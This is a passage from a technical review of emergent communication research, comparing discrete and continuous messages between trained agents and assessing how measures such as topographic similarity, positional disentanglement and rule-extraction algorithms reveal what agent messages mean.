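Noise caused the learned vectors to form clusters that matched those of the landmarks, so most confusions were between neighbours. But the score of −100 is close to the −96 that one-hot agents got with three symbols, so the agents were mostly just naming the cluster. Tucker and colleagues trained the agents with noise but scored them without it, so the table measures how well agents learned despite the noise, not how well a finished code withstands it.

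Continuous messages still scored best in a task where the target could be anywhere. One agent saw the locations of two landmarks, and the other knew which of them was the target, so both had to communicate. Agents using continuous messages scored −97.8, compared with −113.6 for learned vectors and −111.8 for one-hot vectors. The difference between the two discrete methods is smaller than the standard errors of about 3.5. Both discrete methods had only five symbols, and the moving agent ended up at one of a few places regardless of the target's exact location.

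Because the tokens were learned vectors, the researchers could also send the average of two tokens, which wasn't in the discrete vocabulary. The receiver often moved to a point halfway between the two tokens' usual destinations, so it had learned to respond to the space around the tokens as well as to the tokens themselves.

### Tests with people

Tucker and colleagues used this property to test whether agents could understand descriptions written by people. In a referential game with small photographs, a receiver had to tell the target from an image of another class. The ten classes were six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Confusing two animals or two vehicles still earned 0.75 of the full reward, but mistaking an animal for a vehicle earned nothing.

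They trained five teams for each of the 24 possible pairs of one animal and one vehicle, leaving both out of training. During training, 100 labelled examples tied messages to English. The vector for each class came from a language model's embedding of its name, reduced to three numbers. The discrete agents therefore used a fixed codebook instead of developing their own.

For the test, 51 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote 1,257 usable descriptions of the photographs. The program embedded each description in the same way and sent the result to the receiver. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

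| Message | Images | Continuous | Learned-vector design | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | Familiar classes | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Class name | New classes | 55% | 58% | 50% |
| Human description | Familiar classes | 73% | 70% | Not possible |
| Human description | New classes | 53% | 56% | Not possible |

The receivers were fairly accurate when given human descriptions of familiar classes. With new classes they did little better than chance, even though one image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle. They beat continuous agents by only three points on new classes and trailed them by three points on familiar ones.

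Discreteness probably contributed little to this result. The embedding of a person's description is usually not one of the ten tokens, so the receiver in this test was responding to an arbitrary vector. It could do so because the space was meaningfully arranged, which was also true for the continuous agents.

A second experiment put people in the receiver's place. The agents had developed tokens with two numbers each, which the researchers plotted on a map. Participants saw eight of the ten tokens labelled with English class names, along with one unlabelled token. They had to decide whether the unlabelled token stood for an image of an animal or an image of a vehicle.

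They chose correctly 70% of the time, averaged over five separately trained sets of agents. For each set, 36 to 47 people gave 294 to 305 responses. On a similar map made from a language model's word embeddings, 55 people gave 597 responses and were right 66% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

Four sets of agents gave accuracies from 70% to 79%, while the fifth gave 49%, no better than guessing. The task was also easier than understanding a new word, because participants only had to see whether the point was nearer the animals or the vehicles, and the reward scheme had encouraged that separation. Still, participants could not have done this with a one-hot code, because its symbols are all equally far apart.

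### Putting a price on information

In 2022, Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, replaced the token matrix with a noisy codebook, in a method called VQ-VIB. They also changed what the agents maximise:

$$\lambda_U \cdot \text{utility} \;-\; \lambda_I \cdot \text{reconstruction error} \;-\; \lambda_C \cdot I(x; m)$$

Utility is the task reward. The reconstruction error measures how badly an extra network, given only the message, rebuilds what the sender saw. A low error means the message is informative, whether or not the task needs the information. Complexity is the mutual information *I*(*x*; *m*) between what the sender sees, *x*, and its message, *m*. Agents trained only to minimize complexity would stay silent, while those trained only to be informative would describe everything.

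Mutual information is hard to compute, so the method uses an upper limit. For each entry of its output, the sender computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and draws a number from that normal distribution. The program then snaps the resulting vector to the nearest codebook entry, which can't add information. On average, the information from each entry is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

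in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. The cost is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, since the message then says nothing about *x*. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs about 3.3 bits.

As the penalty for complexity increased, agents used fewer of the available entries and used the same message for larger regions of the world. In the task where the target could be anywhere, VQ-VIB agents got higher rewards at the same complexity than agents with a token matrix or one-hot vectors trained on the same objective. Increasing the vocabulary size from 9 to 100 brought VQ-VIB's performance close to that of continuous messages, while the other two discrete methods improved much less. Rewarding informativeness also sped up learning for every kind of message.

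The researchers then compared the agents' colour words with those of people. A sender saw one of 330 colours, and a receiver had to pick it out from two. The human data came from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages name the same colours. The table gives the average difference between each human language and the most similar agent code.

| Agents | Difference from human colour naming |
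|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, full objective | 0.16 |
| One-hot, full objective | 0.16 |
| VQ-VIB, task reward only | 0.42 |

The codes therefore seem to resemble human ones because of the objective rather than the codebook. The codebook contributed an arrangement of colours, in which its vectors formed a circle of hues with black and white in the middle, much as in a standard model of colour perception. Agents using VQ-VIB also got more reward than agents using one-hot messages of the same complexity.

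A later paper, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, reports that stronger pressure for informativeness also helped VQ-VIB agents with harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

### Agents that never trained together

People with different experiences can talk to each other, perhaps because words are discrete. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, tested this idea with autoencoders. Each agent had a sender, which encoded an image, and a receiver, which redrew it. Each agent trained alone, mostly on one category of image, and 5% to 90% of its training data overlapped with the other agents' data. In the test, one agent's sender transmitted to another agent's receiver.

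The discrete agents split the sender's vector into 32 pieces and replaced each piece with the nearest entry in a codebook. The agents' average reconstruction error was lower than that of plain continuous autoencoders by 32.1% on handwritten digits, 10.6% and 3.7% on two sets of photographs, and 7.1% on medical images of the retina.

But the result reversed with a variational autoencoder. It also sends continuous vectors, but it adds noise to them, and a penalty pulls their distribution towards a standard normal distribution. When the agents shared little training data, the variational autoencoder had the lowest error, followed by the codebook and then the plain autoencoder.

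Chen and colleagues found one exception in agents that sent half of each message through a codebook and half as a noisy vector. When more than 90% of the training data overlapped, the discrete half alone gave lower error than the continuous half alone. The advantage disappeared when agents trained with only one kind of message.

These results undermine the claim that discreteness itself helps agents communicate with partners they didn't train with. A plain autoencoder can place its vectors anywhere and at any scale, so two agents trained separately are unlikely to use the same region of space. A codebook restricts the vectors, and the penalty in a variational autoencoder also restricts them by giving every agent the same centre and scale. Such constraints are a more likely explanation than discreteness, although Chen and colleagues leave the cause open.

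The trend with message length also fits this reading, since errors generally fell as the researchers split the vector into more pieces. In the digit version, each codebook entry replaced only two of the vector's 64 numbers, so the code was closer to a rounded vector than to a short sentence. Lower error is also an imperfect sign of understanding, because a receiver can reduce its squared error by drawing something like an average image.

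Continuous messages kept their usual advantage among agents that trained together. When the researchers swapped partners after every update, the plain autoencoder learned fastest.

### Learning single concepts first

Placing similar symbols near each other in a shared space doesn't make a language compositional. Carmeli and colleagues aim for compositionality in "Composition through Decomposition", which teaches agents a codebook of single concepts before having them combine concepts.

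In the first step, *Decompose*, the sender sees 20 objects that share one concept, such as blue. It encodes each object, averages the 20 vectors and sends the codebook entry nearest to the average. Averaging preserves what the objects share and suppresses what differs between them, such as shape. The receiver must then find a blue object among 20 that are not blue.

The agents learn the codebook during this game, using the task, codebook and commitment losses described above. To prevent dead entries, the program tracks how often the sender uses each entry and moves rarely used ones towards the sender's recent outputs.

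In the second step, *Compose*, the objects share several concepts, such as blue and triangle. The sender now transmits one entry for each concept in the phrase, choosing the entries most similar to its averaged vector. The test phrases are combinations that never occurred in training.

The table compares this training with training on whole phrases from the start. Each cell gives the receiver's accuracy (chance is about 0.05), followed by the word-to-concept matching score from *Concept-Best-Matching*.

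| Objects (concepts per phrase) | Codebook, whole phrases only | Codebook, single concepts first | Gumbel-softmax, whole phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects (5) | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.23 |
| Coloured shapes (4) | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.55 |
| Pairs of digits (2) | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.36 / 0.81 |
| Everyday photographs (2) | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.54 |
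| QR codes (5) | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.17 | 0.77 / 0.17 |

The codebook alone was not enough. On the artificial objects, codebook agents that started with whole phrases did badly on both measures, while Gumbel-softmax agents were almost perfectly accurate but used words that didn't match the concepts. Codebook agents that learned single concepts first could often describe new combinations without further training, with an accuracy of 1.00 on artificial objects, 0.81 on shapes and 0.89 on digits.

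The two-step training didn't consistently help the other formats. On artificial objects, it lowered Gumbel-softmax accuracy from 0.99 to 0.74 and barely changed the match, probably because those agents write their words with a recurrent network, which learns to produce only one word in the first step. A codebook sender, by contrast, looks up more entries. This lookup also builds in some of the compositionality, because each entry is the same vector wherever it appears and the order of the words carries no meaning.

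The sender had to see several objects at once for its words to match concepts. When Carmeli and colleagues cut the number of targets in the first step from two to one, accuracy fell only slightly, but the match between words and concepts became almost random. With a single image, the sender can describe any detail that identifies it.

The method depends on a good deal of outside knowledge. Someone has to group the training objects by concept, and the designer sets the message length to the number of concepts in a phrase. The vocabulary size also matched the number of concepts. When agents had 20 entries for ten digits, the digits remained easy to identify, but the match fell from 1.00 to 0.67 because several entries came to stand for the same digit. The sender also can't repeat an entry, so it has no proper way to describe the number 11.

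Results were also much weaker on everyday photographs, where the images in the two steps looked very different. With a single photograph as the target in the second step, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.92, but the match fell from 0.64 to 0.36.

The QR codes encoded the same five-concept descriptions as the artificial objects, but no separate part of their black-and-white patterns stands for a colour or a material. The agents identified the codes almost perfectly without developing words for the concepts. When only the material in one description changed, from "ceramic" to "leather", all five words in the sender's message changed.

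## Reading discrete messages: measures, rules and failures

A researcher could list every symbol the agents sent for the QR codes and still not know what any of them meant. Whether such messages are readable depends on what the reader wants to do with them.

### Ways to inspect a code

Researchers who inspect an emergent language usually do one or more of the following:

- They list when the sender uses each symbol.
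- They train a probe to predict something from the message, such as what the sender saw or what the receiver will do.
- They change part of a message and watch how the receiver's choice changes, as Kaszyński did by blanking out blocks.
- They have a person use the code, as Tucker and colleagues did with tokens on a map.

Lists and probes can show that messages are related to something, but not that the receiver uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows a case where this difference matters. In every round, two agents with partly overlapping interests saw a new table of random payoffs, sent each other one symbol and then chose their actions at the same time. After training, an agent's message carried information about its own next action, with mutual information of 0.20 between the two in games with two actions.

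But the score was also 0.20 when the program replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training. No real message ever arrived, so the agents can't have learned to signal from any benefit it brought. The score was caused by the network's design, in which messages and actions came from the same hidden layer. Training had organised that layer by intended action, so even a message output that was never trained scored 0.17. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the score fell to 0.03.

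Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect on the receiver directly. In a fixed situation, the program feeds the receiver every possible message *m* in turn and records the probability of each action *a*. The causal influence of the message is then

$$\sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

where *p*(*m*) is the sender's probability of sending *m* and *p*(*a*) is the receiver's average probability of action *a*. If the receiver behaves the same way whatever it gets, the result is zero. The program averages the results only after computing them for each situation. Otherwise, a message that leads to one action in half of the games and to another in the rest could appear to have no influence.

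By this test, the messages had essentially no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and in 99.9% of those with eight. Lowe and colleagues don't expect this exact failure to be common, though they think it could occur whenever messages and actions share layers. This failure is less of a worry in referential games, where a receiver that ignored the message could only guess.

### Three measures on a language for four objects

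Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the sender describes each with two symbols. In the compositional code below, the first symbol stands for the colour and the second for the shape. The arbitrary code swaps the messages for the blue circle and the blue square.

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac |
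| Red square | ad | ad |
| Blue circle | bc | bd |
| Blue square | bd | bc |

Topographic similarity is the most widely used measure of compositionality. It tests whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects *i* and *j*, the program computes a distance between the objects, *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), and a distance between their messages, *d*(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ). The score is the correlation between the ranks of the two distances over all pairs:

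$$\text{topsim} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{rank } d(x_i, x_j),\ \text{rank } d(m_i, m_j)\big)$$

The distance between two objects is usually the number of attributes that differ. For two messages, it is usually the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Distance, compositional | Distance, arbitrary |
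|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the compositional code, the two distances always agree, so the score is 1. For the arbitrary code it is −0.5, because the most different objects have similar messages.

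Positional disentanglement, which Chaabouni and colleagues introduced, tests whether each position in the message is about one attribute. For position *j*, let *s*ⱼ be the symbol there, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the attributes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with it. For messages of length *L*,

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1) - I(s_j; a_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

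In the compositional code, the first symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and the second does the reverse. Each position has an entropy of one bit, so both score 1. In the arbitrary code, the first position also scores 1, but the second scores 0 because a *c* could mean a red circle or a blue square, which gives no information about either attribute alone. The arbitrary code therefore averages 0.5.

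Probe accuracy is the share of messages for which a probe's prediction *ŷ* matches the true property *y*:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(m_i) = y_i\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The result depends heavily on the kind of probe. A probe that memorises whole messages can name the shape perfectly in both codes. A linear probe gives every symbol a score, adds the scores up and answers "circle" if the total is positive. It is perfect on the compositional code, but it can get at most three of the four messages right on the arbitrary one. In that code, *ac* and *bd* are circles, so the scores of all four symbols would have to add up to a positive number. But *ad* and *bc* are squares, so the same sum would also have to be negative.

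| Measure | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shape, probe that memorises messages | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, linear probe | 100% | 75% |
| Shape, from the second symbol alone | 100% | 50% |

A score means little unless we know what a random code would score. There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. Eight of them are compositional, and the other 16 have the same topographic similarity and positional disentanglement as the arbitrary code. A random assignment is therefore compositional a third of the time, and the average positional disentanglement is 0.67. Chance has less effect when there are more objects, but many published experiments use only a few dozen.

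### What the scores leave out

Chaabouni and colleagues built three small languages by hand to show how the measures can give different results. Each described 16 objects with two attributes, using three symbols. One language used two symbols for the first attribute and one for the second. Its positional disentanglement was perfect, but its topographic similarity was only 0.82, since changing the first attribute could change either one symbol or two. The other two languages both had a topographic similarity of 0.75. One mostly relied on position. The other used separate symbols for each attribute, so only the count of each symbol mattered, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". This language scored 0.43 on positional disentanglement, but 1 on a variant of the measure that counts symbols and ignores their order.

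*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) makes the same point about the fixed word order that positional disentanglement assumes. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that ordinary features of human languages (free word order, synonyms and words with several meanings) can also lower a compositional language's topographic similarity score.

Some codes follow an exact rule but have no separate part for each attribute. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two language models played a game with objects made of three letters, each with six possible values. Messages were eight binary symbols long, one too few to give each letter its own three-symbol block. In some runs, the models converged on a code that treats the whole object as a single number. Anyone who knows the rule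 can decode every message, including those for new objects, but some symbols depend on more than one letter. Because no single measure covers all these cases, Carmeli and colleagues report five.

Researchers usually want a compositional code because it should let agents describe new combinations, so a good measure of compositionality should predict how well agents do this. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in 141 settings of their reconstruction game. Any of their three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only four settings, about as many as expected by chance from three tests per setting at the 1% level. However, most settings had at most ten successful runs, so the tests would have missed all but very strong correlations.

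One setting with many successful runs provides more convincing evidence. Among languages that gave over 98% accuracy on new combinations, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. Agents can evidently generalise with codes that look disordered on every measure.

High scores are more informative for positional disentanglement than for topographic similarity. Across all settings, 90% of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5 reached more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5.

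*Information Structure in Mappings* gives a different explanation for the weak link between measured structure and generalisation. It describes emergent languages as compositional but so varied that the usual measures miss their structure. In its experiments, regularity correlated strongly with generalisation early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the languages were regular enough to generalise reliably. If that holds in other games, comparing only successful languages at the end of training would make structure look less useful than it was.

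Compositional codes may also be easier to teach. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders and trained new receivers, learning speed had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with positional disentanglement in the setting they studied most closely. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) uses hand-made languages to argue that this depends on the task, and agents can sometimes learn a non-compositional code just as quickly.

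Success also gives little evidence about how a receiver interprets a message. Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, studied receivers that grouped the symbols of each message at random, differently every time. These receivers communicated very accurately when the meanings were simple lists of attributes. They fell behind only when the meanings were nested strings of several kinds of brackets.

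### Extracting rules automatically

A score summarises a whole language in one number, but a reader usually wants a dictionary. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes an algorithm that tries to produce one from a list of messages and the known attributes of the images behind them. It has four steps:

1. Choose an attribute, such as the first shape in the picture, and group the messages by its value.
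2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together from group to group, treat their symbols as one combined pattern.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in all groups, since they can't distinguish anything.

This leaves a list of patterns, each with the attribute values that all its images share. The attributes can include yes-or-no properties that the researchers derive from the basic ones, such as whether both shapes are filled.

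The researchers trained ten senders and ten receivers together on referential games with two sets of images. One set had simple drawings of two shapes, with 100 combinations of first shape, second shape and relative position. The other had photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels. They also varied how image features reached the agents, which accounts for the ranges in the table.

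| Images | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Rules per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of two shapes | 24% to 36% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 6 to 10 |
| Photographs | 94% to 95% | About 0 | 12 to 25 |

The algorithm worked best on the drawings. In the example analysed in detail, messages had ten symbols, but the symbols in seven positions never changed, so the other three carried all the information. For instance, the symbol 10 in all three positions meant two filled shapes of different kinds, without indicating which was which. No pattern corresponded to the relative position of the shapes, which suggests why these agents chose the right picture only 24% of the time.

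With the photographs, the agents succeeded far more often, but the rules were less helpful. In one sender's code, each rule linked a combination of symbols across all the variable positions to one value of one attribute, such as skateboarding for the activity in the picture. The paper calls this language holistic because its messages don't break down into reusable parts. A longer list of rules therefore doesn't indicate a more compositional language.

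ASRD's second step is a weakness because it requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group. If a sender used some symbol for circles 99% of the time, a single exception would hide the rule. For the drawings, the researchers reduced this problem by dropping any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a combination. The algorithm also needs someone to supply the right attributes. And it analyzes only what senders transmit, so it can't distinguish a rule that receivers rely on from an accidental pattern like the one Lowe and colleagues found.

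*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) takes a statistical approach that tolerates exceptions. Its algorithm, CSAR, counts how often each sequence of symbols occurs with each set of meanings and selects the pair with the highest mutual information. It then deletes that pair from the messages and repeats on what is left. On artificial languages with known vocabularies, CSAR recovered the vocabulary much better than the older methods tested alongside it.

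In a game about the shapes and colours in images, one analysis found that the single symbol 32 meant "circle", while 7 followed by 7 meant "not blue". Across five emergent languages, the average unit of meaning was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long, so a dictionary with one entry per symbol would often split these units. The languages also had more synonyms than ambiguous words, probably because ambiguity reduces the agents' reward and synonyms don't.

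CSAR's results cast further doubt on topographic similarity. The language with the lowest topographic similarity, 0.04, had units that almost always stood for exactly one concept, as one would expect in a compositional language. But it also had over 1,100 such units, many of them synonyms, and five languages are too few to establish a pattern.

### The case against equating symbols with readability

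By 2017, several groups had reported that agents playing cooperative games developed languages that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, argued that this happens only if the designer restricts the agents in the right way. In their game, an answerer saw one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, over two rounds, each with a one-symbol question and a one-symbol answer. The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

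| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, or sometimes several pairs. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle.

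The questioner's first symbol indicated which two of the three attributes it wanted, and its second was redundant. The answerer then used its two symbols together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so its second symbol had no meaning without the first. The agents developed this code even though they had three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value.

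The last setting was the only one in which the agents developed a code that people could read. The questioner sent X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y, regardless of the round. Even in this code, the meaning of an answer depends on the question, so a table that listed answer symbols without the questions would be misleading.

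These results show clearly that agents can use discrete symbols perfectly in training without giving them stable meanings. They are weaker evidence that a small vocabulary solves this problem, because the last setting changed both the vocabulary and the answerer's memory, and the improvement can't be credited to either alone. Chaabouni and colleagues also warn that agents may fail to generalise simply because an experiment has so few objects, citing this study as an example.

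In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined what the symbols referred to. They rebuilt Lazaridou and colleagues' 2016 game, in which both agents see the same two photographs. The two photographs always showed different kinds of object, so an observer would expect the symbols to stand for categories such as animals and furniture.

To test this, the researchers looked at the internal vector into which each agent converts an image, and measured how similar the vectors were for each pair of images. After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98. Either agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those of the original image features, which reflect the kind of object well. For example, two pictures of avocados had similar original features, but the sender's vectors for them were far apart, while its vectors for a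 cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical.

Then they replaced the image features with random noise. The agents had trained either on the same two photographs or on different photographs of the same two kinds of object. The second version was meant to encourage them to use concepts. The table gives their success rates; guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
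|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents must have used a method that doesn't depend on objects such as dogs or chairs, since noise contains none. Making the other noise vector in a pair the target changed the sender's most likely symbol in more than 99% of cases. The sender was apparently comparing the two inputs on some low-level property, so that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this".

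The symbols may still have carried information about objects when the agents saw real photographs. Agents trained on different photographs did better on that version than the others, so they had probably learned something about kinds of object. The shortcut also requires a sender that sees both candidates. Havrylov and Titov's sender sees only the target, but *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* points out that agents could still succeed in that game by computing a kind of fingerprint from low-level details, perhaps even individual pixels.

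*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) had two agents on a 5 × 5 grid try to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each agent saw its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and sent one of four symbols at every step. A probe recovered the sender's situation from the symbols the agents had developed with 58% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The probe was 100% accurate on a hand-made code in which each symbol gave the direction of the treasure. The agents finished in 28.7 steps on average with their own code, compared with 43.2 with the hand-made one. The paper concludes that the agents' code was useful but opaque to people.

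The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The probe was bound to be perfect on the hand-made code, because a fixed rule assigned that code's symbols to situations. The emergent code could have carried information that the probe didn't look for. Part of the gap may also come from how often the agents used each symbol. Two of the four symbols made up 77% of messages at one point late in training. If the four situations were equally common, no probe could then have exceeded 73% accuracy, since each of the two common symbols could identify at most one situation.

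The paper also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the emergent symbols, but four symbols allow at most 2 bits, so at least that figure must be wrong or measure something else. The agents also barely needed to communicate, because each could see the treasure, walk there in at most eight steps and wait. The 58% is reasonable evidence that the symbols were related to the situation, but little evidence about whether people could learn to read them.

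### What a finite vocabulary still allows

Even so, some analyses are easier with a finite set of symbols than with arbitrary vectors. Kottur and colleagues could list every possible conversation in their last setting, because there were only 3² × 4² = 144. They arranged these as a tree and recorded when in training each branch took on its final meaning. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% within 25 rounds of training, as most of the meanings settled. The list also exposed the uninterpretable codes that agents sometimes developed even though their messages were discrete.

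Swapping symbols also works on codes too large to read in full. Chaabouni and colleagues studied two languages for objects with two attributes of 100 values each. Both languages used three symbols from a vocabulary of 100 and had over 99% accuracy on new combinations, but they differed greatly in positional disentanglement. The researchers kept the symbols in some positions and shuffled the rest between messages. The table shows how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

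| Positions kept | Score 0.70: attribute 1 | Score 0.70: attribute 2 | Score 0.05: attribute 1 | Score 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 2 only | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 only | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |

The first language is fairly easy to describe. The third symbol gives the first attribute, the second gives the second attribute, and the first symbol resolves any ambiguity in either attribute. In the other language, the receiver needs all three symbols to identify either attribute reliably, so a symbol-by-symbol dictionary would be useless. Because the test uses the receiver's answers, it also avoids the problem of messages that only look meaningful.

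The causal influence formula requires trying every possible message, which soon becomes impractical. Three symbols from a vocabulary of 100 allow a million messages. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample of the messages the sender actually uses. A researcher can also replace one symbol at a time, which takes only 297 trials for a three-symbol message from that vocabulary. Replacing single symbols can miss units of meaning that span several symbols, like those CSAR found.

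Sometimes researchers can also read the code as a written rule. In Anand and colleagues' successful runs, an automatic optimiser wrote the code in plain text into both language models' instructions. They could still communicate after the researchers removed the models' record of past rounds, so the written rule was enough to keep the code working. Small networks trained from scratch produce no such text, so researchers have to work out the networks' codes from messages and behaviour.

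## Reading continuous messages, and direct comparisons with discrete ones

A researcher reading vectors has no list of symbols to start from. Training can still gather a sender's vectors into a few tight groups that work much like words, and a researcher can list those, although Carmeli and colleagues state that continuous communication precludes a discrete language.

### Clusters that form on their own

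Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, looked for such groups in messages that were vectors of two numbers, with no rounding or noise. Each object in their game had five numerical properties, such as size and darkness. The sender got one of ten instructions, such as "the largest" or "the least dark", and the receiver had to find the object that matched it.

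In one version, both agents had the same objects in different orders. In the other, the receiver had entirely different objects, so describing the sender's target would not help, and the message had to convey the instruction. Games had 5, 10 or 15 objects. The "strict" games had ten, and each was the answer to exactly one instruction.

The analysis had four steps:

1. Collect the trained sender's vectors for 100 sets of objects, each combined with every instruction.
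2. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with close neighbours into clusters. It doesn't know which instruction produced which vector.
3. Label each cluster with its most common instruction and compute an F1 score.
4. Average ten vectors from one cluster, which gives a message the sender never produced, and pass it to the receiver.

The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of a cluster's vectors that fit its label, with recall *R*, the share of that label's vectors that are in the cluster:

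$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A cluster that held all the vectors for two instructions, in equal numbers, would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Objects | Receiver's objects | Accuracy | Cluster F1 | Accuracy with cluster averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, strict | Same | 63.8% | 1.00 | 63.4% |
| 10, strict | Different | 60.2% | 0.90 | 55.4% |
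| 5 | Same | 49.4% | 0.99 | 46.9% |
| 5 | Different | 43.6% | 0.54 | 29.4% |
| 10 | Same | 33.1% | 1.00 | 32.6% |
| 10 | Different | 31.9% | 0.99 | 31.5% |
| 15 | Same | 27.6% | 1.00 | 28.2% |
| 15 | Different | 28.0% | 1.00 | 27.9% |

In most settings the clusters matched the instructions almost perfectly, and the receiver performed about as well with a cluster's average as with a real message. The vectors therefore worked almost like ten separate symbols, even though the agents learned through ordinary backpropagation throughout.

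The low accuracy is probably due mostly to the receiver, not the messages. The receiver was a small network that had to output all five properties of the target instead of choosing from a list. Where the F1 score is 1, the vector identifies the instruction, so a perfect receiver could always find the right object.

The exception is the game with five objects that differed between the agents, where real messages gave 43.6% accuracy and cluster averages gave 29.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. The receiver was evidently using differences between messages that the algorithm had put in the same cluster. Lan and colleagues used the same distance setting for every game, and a different one might have worked better here.

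They also moved a message gradually from one cluster to another, measuring how well the receiver followed each of the two instructions along the way, and found that the boundaries between clusters were fairly sharp. In Tucker and colleagues' navigation task, by contrast, the average of two tokens often sent the receiver to a point halfway between two places. The tasks probably explain the difference, since there is a place halfway between two landmarks but no instruction halfway between "largest" and "least dark".

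The clusters had no compositional structure that Lan and colleagues could find. If they had, the vector for "largest" should follow from three others:

$$m_{\text{largest}} = m_{\text{darkest}} - m_{\text{least dark}} + m_{\text{smallest}}$$

When the receiver got vectors computed this way, its accuracy fell by at least about 24 percentage points in every setting, to between 4% and 17%. A small network that could learn any rule for combining the three vectors did no better on a property left out of its training. A compositional code would have needed only two numbers, one for the property and one for largest or smallest.

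These results show that a continuous channel does not rule out discrete messages, but the game made such messages likely. The sender's input already included a one-hot vector for the instruction, and when the agents had different objects, the instruction was all the sender could usefully convey. The clusters are more surprising when both agents had the same objects, because the sender could have described the target instead. There is less reason to expect clusters when the useful information varies smoothly, as a location does.

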